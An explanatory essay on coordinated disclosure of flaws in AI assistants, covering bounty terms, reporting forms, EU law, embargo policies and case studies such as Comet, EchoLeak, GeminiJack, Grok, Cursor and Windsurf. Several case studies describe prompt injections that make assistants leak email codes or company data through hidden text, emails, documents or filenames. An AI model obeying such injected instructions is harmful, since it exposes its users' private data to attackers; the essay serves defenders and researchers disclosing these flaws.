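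Eligibility for a bounty may depend on the researcher's nationality or on staying silent, so it helps to read the terms before submitting. Piao and colleagues found only 33 programmes that accepted AI flaws and published their reward amounts. Twenty of them used the same price list for AI and conventional flaws. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine offered more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. The top reward for an AI flaw never exceeded the top reward for a conventional one. Presenting a finding as an AI flaw therefore seldom lowers the advertised reward, but the study did not examine what vendors actually paid.

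### One report for several vendors

A researcher whose exploit works on four assistants has to file four reports, each on a different form. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had four required fields, while CISA's had at least 18. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

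Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. An injection exploit found in testing would normally get no, yes and no. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and refers the reporter to the proper authorities.
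2. The form shows the fields relevant to that kind of flaw. Six are required, and a full report can have up to 30.
3. The reporter names the affected products, and FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases that could receive the report.
4. The reporter either downloads the report and sends it privately, or selects recipients and has FLARE-AI deliver it. FLARE-AI does not store the report by default.

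Each recipient gets the same information in a format that its software can read, and FLARE-AI can convert the report to the layouts that bodies such as CERT/CC use. This removes most of the retyping, but an injection report would still need separate results for each product. An exploit that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts on one assistant may succeed in only 2 of 20 on another, and the second vendor needs to know that before it starts testing.

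Vendors that receive the reports at the same time may still fix the flaw at different times. The form has fields for a disclosure timeline and an embargo request, but someone has to get four companies to agree on a date. CERT/CC does this kind of coordination, and FLARE-AI's design brings it in for flaws that affect many systems. The reporter should also check the list of recipients, because it can include public incident databases. The design limits these databases to public information, but a mistake could end the embargo for everyone.

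Longpre and colleagues based FLARE-AI's design on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some security researchers also tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options that these trials had exposed. The trials did not measure whether vendors triage FLARE-AI reports faster or whether people report more flaws, which the team leaves to future work.

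### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Vendors have mostly been free to decide whether to accept reports at all. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will change this for many products sold in the EU from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, and remedy vulnerabilities "without delay". The contact point must not rely on automated tools alone. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the flaw, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too risky.

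The last duty should make silent fixes much harder to justify for the products it covers. It is less clear how the duty applies when a vendor changes an assistant on its own servers and users have nothing to install. The Act's vulnerability-handling duties include neither a deadline for answering researchers nor a safe harbour, so a vendor could comply while promising researchers as little as Cognition does on both points.

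NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page (2026) confirms that mandatory reporting by manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These reporting duties cover products already on the market, whereas the duties that start in 2027 will apply to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

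A researcher's private report does not normally start this clock. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and a test on the researcher's own account doesn't qualify. But a researcher who finds signs of a real attack should put them at the top of the report, because they may oblige the vendor to act within a day. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer complaint or a media report can also start the clock.

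Whether the Act covers an AI assistant depends mainly on how the vendor supplies it. Its definitions suggest the following:

| Product | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Coding agent or assistant installed on a computer | Covered |
| Phone app whose model runs on the vendor's servers | Covered, including the servers that the app needs in order to work |
| Web browser with a built-in assistant | Covered, with stricter checks because it is a browser |
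| General-purpose voice assistant for the home | Covered, with stricter checks |
| Assistant available only through a website | Probably outside, unless the website supports a product that is covered |
| Another company's model that an app reaches over the internet | Probably not part of the app, unless the app's maker is responsible for its design |
| Open-source agent that its makers do not monetise | Generally outside |

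The Act could therefore cover an assistant's phone app but not its website, even if the same injection works on both. The NIS 2 Directive, a separate EU law on network security, applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers, which may include some vendors of website-only assistants. For products it covers, the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". That seems broad enough to include prompt injection, even if a vendor's own policy excludes it.

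## Choosing how long to wait before publishing

The Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for manufacturers but lets researchers choose their own publication dates. It is best to choose a date before sending the report, because a vendor may see it as a threat if it first comes up during a disagreement. Using a published policy is easiest, but these policies differ a good deal, and two of the best known changed in November 2026.

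### The embargo rules in force

Project Zero currently follows the rule Silvanovich announced on 13 November. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) cover flaws the two labs find in other people's software. SplxAI's *Responsible disclosure policy* and Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* come from firms that sell security testing for AI systems, so prompt injections probably make up a larger share of their reports.

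| Organisation | Embargo | Clock starts | Grounds for more time | Grounds for publishing sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Report to the vendor | None, apart from rare exceptions such as some hardware flaws | Details already public, vendor's request, or active exploitation |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | Report to the vendor | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress; longer for unusually complex repairs | A patch, or active exploitation (7 days) |
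| OpenAI | No fixed length | No clock | Not needed | Vendor's consent; without it, active exploitation, an unresponsive or negligent vendor, a need to protect users or the public, or a legal duty |
| SplxAI | 90 days | First contact with the vendor | A vendor that communicates well and is working on a fix | A patch |
| Mindgard | 30 days in one clause, 90 in another | First report | Up to 30 days, renewable, for demonstrated progress | Active exploitation, severe safety risk or widespread abuse |

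Project Zero's rule is the strictest, because a vendor has almost no way to delay publication. Until November, a vendor about to release a patch could get 14 extra days, and Project Zero withheld the details for 30 days after a timely patch. Silvanovich gives two reasons for ending these concessions. Attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so secrecy after the patch protects few people. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

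Losing the 14-day grace period could matter a lot. Of the 1,927 reports that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published 60 without a patch. If vendors had taken just as long under the new rule, Project Zero would have published 298 unfixed flaws, or 15% of the total instead of 3%. Some vendors would surely have worked faster, so the true figure would have been lower.

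Vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that shortening the disclosure deadline all at once could put users at risk. They also thought that vendors might fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, or give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in steps.

Anthropic is moving in the same direction but has had trouble keeping to its existing 90-day limit. About three weeks after Anthropic launched a public dashboard of its findings, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted ten that were past the deadline and still secret. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. On 2 November the dashboard showed that Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Many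 of the others may be recent reports, but with such a backlog, strict deadlines would mean publishing many unfixed flaws.

The new limits don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic has not said which deadline those findings follow. The limits also don't cover flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own products. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic asks those researchers to reveal nothing, including the existence of a flaw, until it gives written permission. A researcher who found a flaw in Claude and published it on the schedule Anthropic uses for other vendors' flaws could therefore break those terms.

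OpenAI's approach suits a finder who expects to cooperate with the vendor for a long time, but it gives a slow vendor no deadline. Mindgard's 30-day figure seems to be the one that applies, since the policy places emergency measures before "Day 30". Anyone who borrows from these policies should put a calendar date in the report.

### What secrecy costs and what publication costs

An embargo keeps the flaw from attackers who would otherwise learn of it through publication. It does not stop attackers who already know about the flaw, and it leaves users without a warning. Whether waiting does more good than harm depends on how easily others can rediscover the flaw, whether users can protect themselves, and whether the vendor can fix it.

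Suppose many companies use the accountant's mail assistant described earlier. The figures here are invented, and only the pattern matters. While the flaw is secret, criminals find it at a rate of r per day, and once they find it, they rob one company a day. Publication attracts imitators and raises thefts to ten a day, or seven if 30% of customers hear the warning and disconnect their company drives. If left alone, the vendor would finish a fix on day 120.

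The chance that criminals have found the flaw by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up these chances gives the expected number of thefts during T days of secrecy:

T − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

If r is 0.5% a day, criminals have an even chance of finding the flaw within about 20 weeks, and the formula gives 0.1 thefts in 7 days, 18 in 90 and 30 in 120. If r is 5%, they have an even chance within two weeks, and the thefts come to 1, 70 and 100. Adding the thefts between publication and the fix gives these totals:

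| Assumptions | 7-day embargo | 90-day embargo | 180-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rediscovery, fix on day 120 whatever happens | 791 | 228 | 30 |
| Slow rediscovery, fix at most 5 days after publication | 35 | 53 | 30 |
| Fast rediscovery, fix at most 5 days after publication | 36 | 105 | 100 |
| Fast rediscovery, no fix for a year, 95% of customers disconnect | 180 | 208 | 253 |

In the first three rows, the flaw is fixed before the 180-day embargo ends, so publication does no harm. That embargo is clearly the best choice when rediscovery is slow and publicity doesn't hurry the vendor. When rediscovery is fast and the vendor reacts to publicity, a seven-day embargo is much better. But a researcher can't count on the vendor reacting within five days, as the long-public image leak in ChatGPT showed.

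The table may overstate thefts under the 90-day embargo, because a vendor that knows the deadline may finish its fix before then. With slow rediscovery and a fix on day 90, the total would be 18 thefts, lower than any total in the table. Deadlines are meant to get vendors to finish in time, and most of Project Zero's deadlines have done so.

In the last row, publishing early is best because nearly everyone can act on the warning. If only 30% of customers disconnected, waiting would be better, with about 2,500 thefts over the year after a 7-day embargo and about 1,450 after a 180-day one. The lack of a fix therefore justifies early publication only if users can do something to protect themselves.

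Severity multiplies every figure in the table, so it doesn't change their order. Silvanovich gives a similar reason for Project Zero's single deadline: a flaw's severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find it. Anthropic nevertheless gives vendors less time for serious flaws. This makes sense if a vendor has a long queue of flaws to fix, because it can use the shorter deadline to decide which to fix first.

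When attackers are already using the flaw, an embargo mostly keeps the information from potential victims. Project Zero and Anthropic both cut the waiting period to seven days in that case, and Anthropic may add seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix.

### Weeks for Comet, months for EchoLeak and GeminiJack

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, hidden text in a comment made the assistant fetch a login code from the user's Gmail and post it publicly, which let the attacker into the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant. The timeline is theirs:

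- On 25 July 2025, they reported the flaw.
- On 27 July, Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix, which failed a retest the next day.
- On 11 August, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication.
- On 13 August, the attack appeared to have stopped working.
- On 20 August, 26 days after the report, Brave published.

Further testing showed that Perplexity had still not fully blocked this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. More trials before publication might have revealed the incomplete fix. A longer embargo alone might not have helped, since Brave already believed the flaw was gone. As an easy precaution, Comet's users could stop asking the assistant to read pages while they were logged in to their email.

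Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, waited much longer to publish EchoLeak. With this exploit, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect private data and send it out without the user clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives the timeline according to Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss. Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and discovered related problems in May. Aim published on 11 June. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* instead reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it because of the problems it found in May.

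Gruss thought five months was very long and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, since Aim had to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

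A strict 90-day limit would have expired in April, or on 1 May at the latest, before the repair was complete. An attacker would have needed only a victim's email address, and few office workers could have changed how their employer's Copilot handled mail. If Microsoft is right that nobody exploited the flaw, waiting was the better choice for its customers. Waiting served users of other assistants less well. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. Aim hoped publication would alert other vendors with similar flaws, but they could not react to the research while it was secret.

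Noma Security, an AI security firm, published the GeminiJack exploit about six months after reporting it to Google. It had found that hidden instructions in a shared document, email or calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak company data when an employee ran an ordinary search. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* dates the report to June 2025 and the completed fix to November, while SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* puts the report in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Google confirmed receipt only in August, and Noma published on 8 December. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw.

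Google separated its Vertex AI Search service from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both retrieve documents, which probably justified waiting more than 90 days. But the attack sent data out through the web address of an image, the same route that Rehberger had reported to Google in Colab in 2023. Anyone who had read about the earlier leaks could have tried it on Gemini Enterprise, so secrecy offered less protection than it would have for a new technique. Because each organisation chooses which data sources Gemini Enterprise can search, an early warning to restrict those sources, without the details of the attack, might have helped.

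### Bargury's objection to private reports

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI agent security firm Zenity, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that embargoes make little sense for most injections. When a vendor blocks one malicious prompt, another usually appears, often on the same day. Calling the first one "fixed" therefore gives users a false sense of security, because it leads them to see injection as a series of bugs that vendors repair rather than a consequence of how much power the vendor has given the assistant. Bargury thinks organisations need to see successful attacks to decide how much of this risk to accept.

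Bargury would treat malicious prompts like malware. When defenders find a new virus, they share a fingerprint of it, called a hash, as soon as they can, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a fix to Windows. Bargury would still privately report mistakes in an assistant's architecture, which a vendor may have made unknowingly and can correct.

Comet's history supports the first part of the argument. Brave later found that nearly invisible text in screenshots could also hijack the browser, and in the follow-up that Willison quoted, it called indirect prompt injection a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers. The malware comparison is weaker. A hash identifies a virus without letting anyone build it, whereas a published prompt can be the whole attack. Publishing only a hash of the prompt would barely help defenders, because changing one word changes the hash. Users whose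 assistant runs on the vendor's servers also usually can't install their own filters.

The main reply to Bargury is that a vendor can close a particular leak route even though it can't stop injection. Microsoft did this in Bing Chat, and Google did it in Gemini Enterprise. Google had also protected its Gemini assistant against leaks through images when the security firm Tenable found that data could also leak through Gemini's web browsing tool. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the firm reported the problem on 16 April 2025, and Google later made a change that stops injected instructions from using that route. The private report was worthwhile here, although the case also shows that an attacker can move from one route to the next.

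Since Bargury accepts private reports about architecture, the two positions are closer than the essay's title suggests. How long to wait depends on what the researcher has found. If it is a new way for data to leave, or a tool the assistant can use without asking, an embargo gives the vendor time to repair it, but there is little reason to wait if it is only a new wording that gets past a filter. Mindgard makes a similar distinction, and may refuse to count a repair as complete if simple rewording gets around it. If only retraining the model would remove the flaw, Mindgard will consider a longer embargo, provided the vendor protects users with filters or similar measures in the meantime.

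If attackers can easily write their own prompts, publishing one adds little to what they can do. In the worked case, if criminals already know about the flaw and publication doubles the number of thefts, a warning reduces total thefts only if more than half of the customers act on it. If publication multiplies thefts by ten, more than 90% would have to act. Bargury's argument is therefore strongest when the technique is familiar and users can easily restrict the assistant.

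### Embargoes when AI tools find the same flaws

In April and May 2026, open-source developers debated on the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes were still worth the trouble. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, opened the discussion with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). The projects were receiving a flood of reports from people who used language models to search their code. Stanley was inclined to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

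Jacob Bachmeyer argued that developers should treat flaws found by asking an AI model as already public, because a model will probably give a similar answer to the next person who asks. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, was increasingly doing this already, and wrote that "Embargoes now play against security". He released fixes quickly and left unnecessary details out of the public description of each change.

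Several developers had seen flaws rediscovered. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it took to accept a fix. Douglas Bagnall (2026) of Samba, a file-sharing program, estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs were reported more than once. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle said kernel and DNS server maintainers were coming to similar conclusions. These are impressions from people burdened by embargoes, and the duplicate reports came only from people who chose to report. Still, attackers can use the same tools and don't announce what they find.

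Embargoes also slow repairs, because many more people could work on a fix if the report were published on arrival. Stanley explained in his follow-up that his projects allowed embargoes of at most 90 days, but that the volume of private reports was causing accidental leaks. Some developers were pasting private reports into public AI services to get help with fixes.

Stanley also passed on arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. They said that some AI companies' business contracts bar training on customers' data, and that even when a service does train on it, the information takes about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than the embargo. They also argued that searching with these models is slow and expensive, so a flaw that someone could find won't necessarily be found soon. This last argument seems the weakest, since Kroah-Hartman has seen duplicates within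 days.

Bagnall made a better argument for coordination, which is that language models also make it easier to build an attack from a patch, so it matters more that everyone installs the patch at the same time. Yves-Alexis Perez complained that Tarreau's quiet fixes hid security changes from people who build products on the software. Kroah-Hartman answered that EU reporting duties would give them a list to follow, though not until the end of 2027.

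The sharpest objection came from ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to the cloud software project OpenStack. After one of them was made public, the company wrote that it would not have reported that flaw if it had known this would happen. ROI AI was posting from a sales address, and Bachmeyer suspected that its messages were machine-written marketing. The objection still deserves an answer, because a project that publishes reports as soon as they arrive may receive fewer of them. In the exchange that ROI AI quoted, Bachmeyer argued that a duplicate report should be the signal to end the embargo and fix the flaw faster. Stanley reserved embargoes for cases that needed them.

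The debate concerned flaws in source code, and only part of it applies to injections. An outsider usually can't search the code of an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers, but can have a language model write and test hundreds of malicious emails. Even in 2022, before such tools were common, Goodside publicly demonstrated the flaw in GPT-3 about four months after Preamble's private report. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a strong reason to keep embargoes on injections short. Bagnall's concern about patches applies mainly to coding agents on programmers' own computers. Bachmeyer's signal is useful for hosted assistants too. A researcher can ask the vendor whether anyone else has reported the same flaw, and agree that a second report will bring the publication date forward.

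A researcher can also warn users before publishing the details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Project Zero was still doing this in November 2026, when its *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws it had reported to Apple a few days earlier. Willis intended the notices mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. For a prompt injection, the notice would also need to name a precaution, such as disconnecting the company drive, because users otherwise can't tell what to change. That gives attackers a hint, though most already know to try an assistant that reads outside email and can open private files. Anthropic's bounty terms would forbid even a notice like this without the company's permission.

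## What to do when the vendor does not answer

An embargo is based on the assumption that someone at the vendor has read the report. But some vendors never reply, and others confirm receipt and then stop responding. The researcher first has to find out whether the report was lost or the vendor rejected it without saying so. A lost report only needs to be resent, but a vendor that has rejected a report is unlikely to act on a second copy.

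### Telling a lost report from a refused one

When a report gets lost, the researcher usually has no ticket number or automatic confirmation. HackerOne sends a confirmation as soon as someone submits a report, and says triage typically takes two to four business days. A researcher who gets no confirmation there can assume that the submission failed. Silence after an email is harder to interpret, because the vendor may not send confirmations.

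RCE Security, a security firm, gives vendors 14 days to respond and then publishes. It justifies this limit by saying that in 95% of its past attempts, a vendor that missed it was unlikely ever to respond, but it doesn't say how many attempts there were. Fourteen days seems too short when a researcher has tried only one channel. In the Cursor case described below, the vendor took 31 days to answer, and only after the researchers looked for another way to contact it.

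A refusal normally comes with a label, such as "Informative", "Not Applicable" or "won't fix". xAI gave Rehberger one when he reported several ways to manipulate its Grok assistant and leak data from it. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes Rehberger as saying that he answered xAI's questions over several weeks before it closed every issue as "Informational". He then published. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* adds that xAI saw no practical impact in a leak of users' chat messages. Rehberger disagreed, but he knew xAI's position.

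According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor's refusal ends the reporter's implied obligation to coordinate, provided the vendor has had a chance to review the report. VulnCheck says its usual timeline may no longer apply once a vendor declines to fix a flaw or issue an advisory. Bounty platforms are stricter. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last revised on 27 July 2026, generally require the vendor's agreement before a researcher publishes a report that the vendor closed as "Informative". After a refusal, a researcher who reported by email may therefore be free to publish, while one who reported through HackerOne may still need the vendor's agreement.

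The hardest case is a vendor that confirms receipt and then stops replying. It may be working on a fix, or it may have rejected the report without telling anyone. The researcher should ask whether the vendor accepts the finding and when it expects to change the product. CERT/CC considers a vendor non-responsive if the researcher has tried repeatedly to reach it and heard nothing for at least two weeks, and the agreed publication date has passed. If the parties never agreed on a date, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last response.

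### The escalation steps

If the researcher who reported the flaw in the accountant's mail assistant on 3 November 2026 hears nothing, the schedule below is one reasonable way to proceed. It uses CERT/CC's periods where they exist and assumes that CERT/CC takes the case and contacts the vendor on the day the researcher asks.

| Step | Date | What to send | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up | 10 November | The original report again, with its date and a request to confirm receipt | Everything, from anyone outside the vendor's security team |
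| Try a second channel | 17 November | A request for a security contact | The exploit, and in public also the feature and type of flaw |
| Ask a platform or coordinator | 1 December | The full report and a record of every attempt to reach the vendor | Real users' data; nothing goes public yet |
| Give dated notice | 8 January | A draft of the article and its publication date | The draft, from everyone except the vendor and coordinator |
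| Publish | 15 January | The risk, the affected versions, precautions and the timeline | The planted text and anything else that works as a ready-made attack |

As a second channel, the researcher can look for another security address, a bounty programme or a named member of the security staff. If the only option is a public post, it should say only that the researcher needs a security contact.

The vendor may answer by inviting the researcher into a private bounty programme. It is important to read the terms before accepting, because these programmes impose strict non-disclosure by default. HackerOne tells researchers who intend to publish anything not to join them. *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, an earlier version of its guidance, suggested writing to the vendor's security team outside the programme instead, but warned that the programme's safe harbour might not then apply.

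HackerOne has a disclosure assistance service for researchers who can't reach an organisation. Its staff check the flaw and try to make contact, and they close the case if nobody responds within 30 days. HackerOne also mediates disputes over reports already on its platform. According to its *Hacker Mediation*, HackerOne can't overrule the vendor, and mediation is open only to researchers with at least 200 reputation points and a minimum score for the quality of past reports, which excludes most newcomers.

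CERT/CC is the better choice for a researcher who wants the process to end on a known date, because it begins planning publication 45 days after its first attempt to reach the vendor. It passes the reporter's name to the vendor unless asked not to, and it can assign a CVE when the vendor won't. It also posts the vendor's own statement, even one that disputes the finding. CERT/CC regards the reporter as the owner of the information and free to publish at any time. It may decline the case, however, and the researcher in the example could then give notice on 15 December, six weeks after the report, and publish a week later.

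The notice gives the vendor a last chance to prepare. CERT/CC recommends sending a courtesy copy of the planned publication a few days ahead. The notice should not mention money. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced vendors react badly even to a question about bounties in a first message, because it can look like a demand for payment. A deadline would make that impression much worse.

The researcher should retest the current version just before publishing. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), Manifold Security had found a set of flaws that let a project folder's settings run commands through coding agents. It retested them on 1 September, the day before the article appeared, so it could tell users that three agents had fixes and four flaws still worked.

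An article about a prompt injection can usually leave out the planted text, since customers of the mail assistant need to know only the risk and the precaution of disconnecting the company drive. If attackers are already using the flaw, the researcher should skip the remaining steps and publish whatever advice is available.

### Mindgard's report on Cursor

The best-documented recent case of a vendor failing to answer involves a flaw in the Windows version of Cursor that was not a prompt injection and did not involve a language model. When someone opened a project, Cursor searched several places, including the project folder, for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. If an attacker had put a malicious program named git.exe in that folder, Cursor ran it without asking. The case is well documented because Mindgard published a dated account, Cursor replied in public, and journalists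 checked parts of both, which is rare for injection reports.

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) gives this timeline:

- On 15 December 2025, Mindgard found the flaw and emailed the address in Cursor's security.txt file. It asked for confirmation three days later.
- On 13 January 2026, it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor.
- On 15 January, Cursor's head of security replied that an automated invitation to its private HackerOne programme had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report there.
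- On 16 January, Mindgard found the report closed as "Informative" and out of scope. It objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report.
- On 20 January, HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.
- Between 16 February and 1 April, Mindgard asked for news four times, once by writing directly to Cursor's head of security, and got nothing from Cursor.
- On 1 June, it told HackerOne that it intended to publish.
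- On 14 July, it published full details, 211 days after the first report.

The report was lost for the first month, although Cursor promised on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days (The Hacker News, 2026). Three more emails to the same address might have achieved nothing. The public request for a contact worked, and it revealed nothing about the flaw.

By CERT/CC's test, Cursor was non-responsive by early March, more than four months before Mindgard published. Mindgard's own policy allowed it to publish from 15 March at the latest. Mindgard doesn't say why it waited longer, but HackerOne's rules are probably the reason. Under HackerOne's guidelines at the time, a researcher could publish as a last resort if a vendor had provided no disclosure timeline after 180 days, and 14 July was exactly 180 days after Mindgard submitted the report on the platform. The clause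 may not have covered a private programme, where a vendor's own terms take precedence. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a critique of four bounty platforms, called this clause the only explicit right on any of them to publish without the vendor's consent.

HackerOne narrowed the clause 13 days after Mindgard published. The 180 days now run from a formal request for disclosure that the vendor ignores, the researcher has to follow up at least every 30 days, and the programme's policy can rule out publication. If Mindgard's message of 1 June had counted as such a request, Mindgard would have had to wait until 28 November to publish. On a strict reading, it might never have been allowed to, because researchers can request disclosure only of closed reports and HackerOne had reopened this one. Under that reading, a vendor could keep a report secret by never closing it.

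Mindgard's handling had weaknesses too. Its timeline includes no contact with CERT/CC and no advance copy of the article sent to Cursor. Mindgard described the flaw as still present in the latest version it had tested, but it told The Hacker News that this was version 3.2.16, which it had last checked on 30 April. By July, Cursor was on version 3.11, which is later than 3.2.16. Retesting on the morning of publication would have taken minutes and prevented much of the confusion that followed.

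Mindgard advised companies to block the file from running inside project folders, and individuals to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine. Publishing the details was easier to justify because anyone could already work out the attack from the advice to companies. By contrast, a researcher reporting a prompt injection can name the dangerous connection without supplying the text that exploits it.

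### Cursor's reply and the disputed date of the fix

On 15 July, the day after Mindgard published, Cursor said in a user forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), that it had found the report outside the scope of its bounty programme. Under what Cursor calls a shared responsibility model, customers decide which code repositories and other content to let in, and the programme generally excludes attacks that depend on malicious content already being there. Cursor added that the flaw affected only Windows, and only folders containing a file with that exact name. It also admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and took responsibility.

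Mindgard had therefore spent months asking Cursor for news of a fix, though at some point Cursor had decided the report was out of scope. Cursor doesn't say when. If Cursor had told Mindgard in January, the two could have had their public argument about responsibility six months sooner, and users could have taken precautions in the meantime.

Cursor told worried customers to use Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) objected that the setting is off by default, which Oasis Security had also found, according to The Hacker News (2025). Mindgard added that restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Neither side showed whether the setting stopped this attack, though Mindgard could have tested it. The answer depends on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after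 checking if the folder was trusted.

Cursor later changed the behaviour anyway. In an update dated August 2026, it announced that the editor now finds Git by a checked, absolute path and refuses to use any copy inside the open folder. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

Whether Cursor had already fixed the flaw before Mindgard published is disputed:

| Source | What it reports about the fix |
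|---|---|
| Cursor spokesperson, quoted in It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026) | "we are addressing this", just after publication |
| Cursor's forum post of 15 July | No mention of a fix |
| Press reports cited by a customer in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026) | A Cursor spokesperson said the company addressed the flaw on 13 July |
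| Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* | Cursor patched silently, shortly before publication |
| Mindgard's second article | No fix yet |
| Cursor's update of August | Fixed; install 3.13.25 or later |

The customer's test is the most useful evidence for an early fix. On what they called a recent build, a planted git.exe no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust off. But the customer gave neither the version nor the date, so the test shows only that the behaviour had changed by the time they wrote. Mindgard's denial is weak evidence against an early fix, because Mindgard had tested nothing newer than April's version.

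The accounts may be compatible. Cursor could have made a first change on 13 July and completed it in a later version, and the spokesperson who said "we are addressing this" may not have known. Testing the last build before 13 July and the first one after it would settle the question. So far, 3.13.25 is the first version that Cursor has named as safe, and the earlier date comes from a quotation in the press. The time to fix is 210 days if 13 July is right. Counting to the August notice gives at least 229 days, though Cursor may have released that version some days earlier.

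This uncertainty affected customers. The customer who ran the test said their company had suspended its use of Cursor and that its security team would not accept news articles as proof of a fix. VulnCheck, not Cursor, assigned the flaw's public identifier on 17 July, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026).

### Four injection reports that got little or no answer

In the summer of 2025, two security firms reported prompt injections in Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in AI agent, within about two weeks of each other. Their timelines are the only accounts of the exchanges, and they look quite different.

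Tenable found that instructions in a file's name could make Windsurf send information about the user and the project to an outside website. According to its advisory, *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, Tenable emailed Windsurf on 15 July and again on 23 July. Windsurf replied on 23 July and asked Tenable to use HackerOne, but agreed to continue by email when Tenable said it could not. In August Windsurf put the flaw in its queue, and on 5 September it said it was still considering a solution and believed that some existing protections helped. Tenable suggested having the agent ask the user before opening a web address. Windsurf did not reply to that suggestion, or to reminders on 2 and 9 October that Tenable would publish on 13 October. Tenable published the advisory on 14 October, 91 days after first reporting the flaw, with no fix available.

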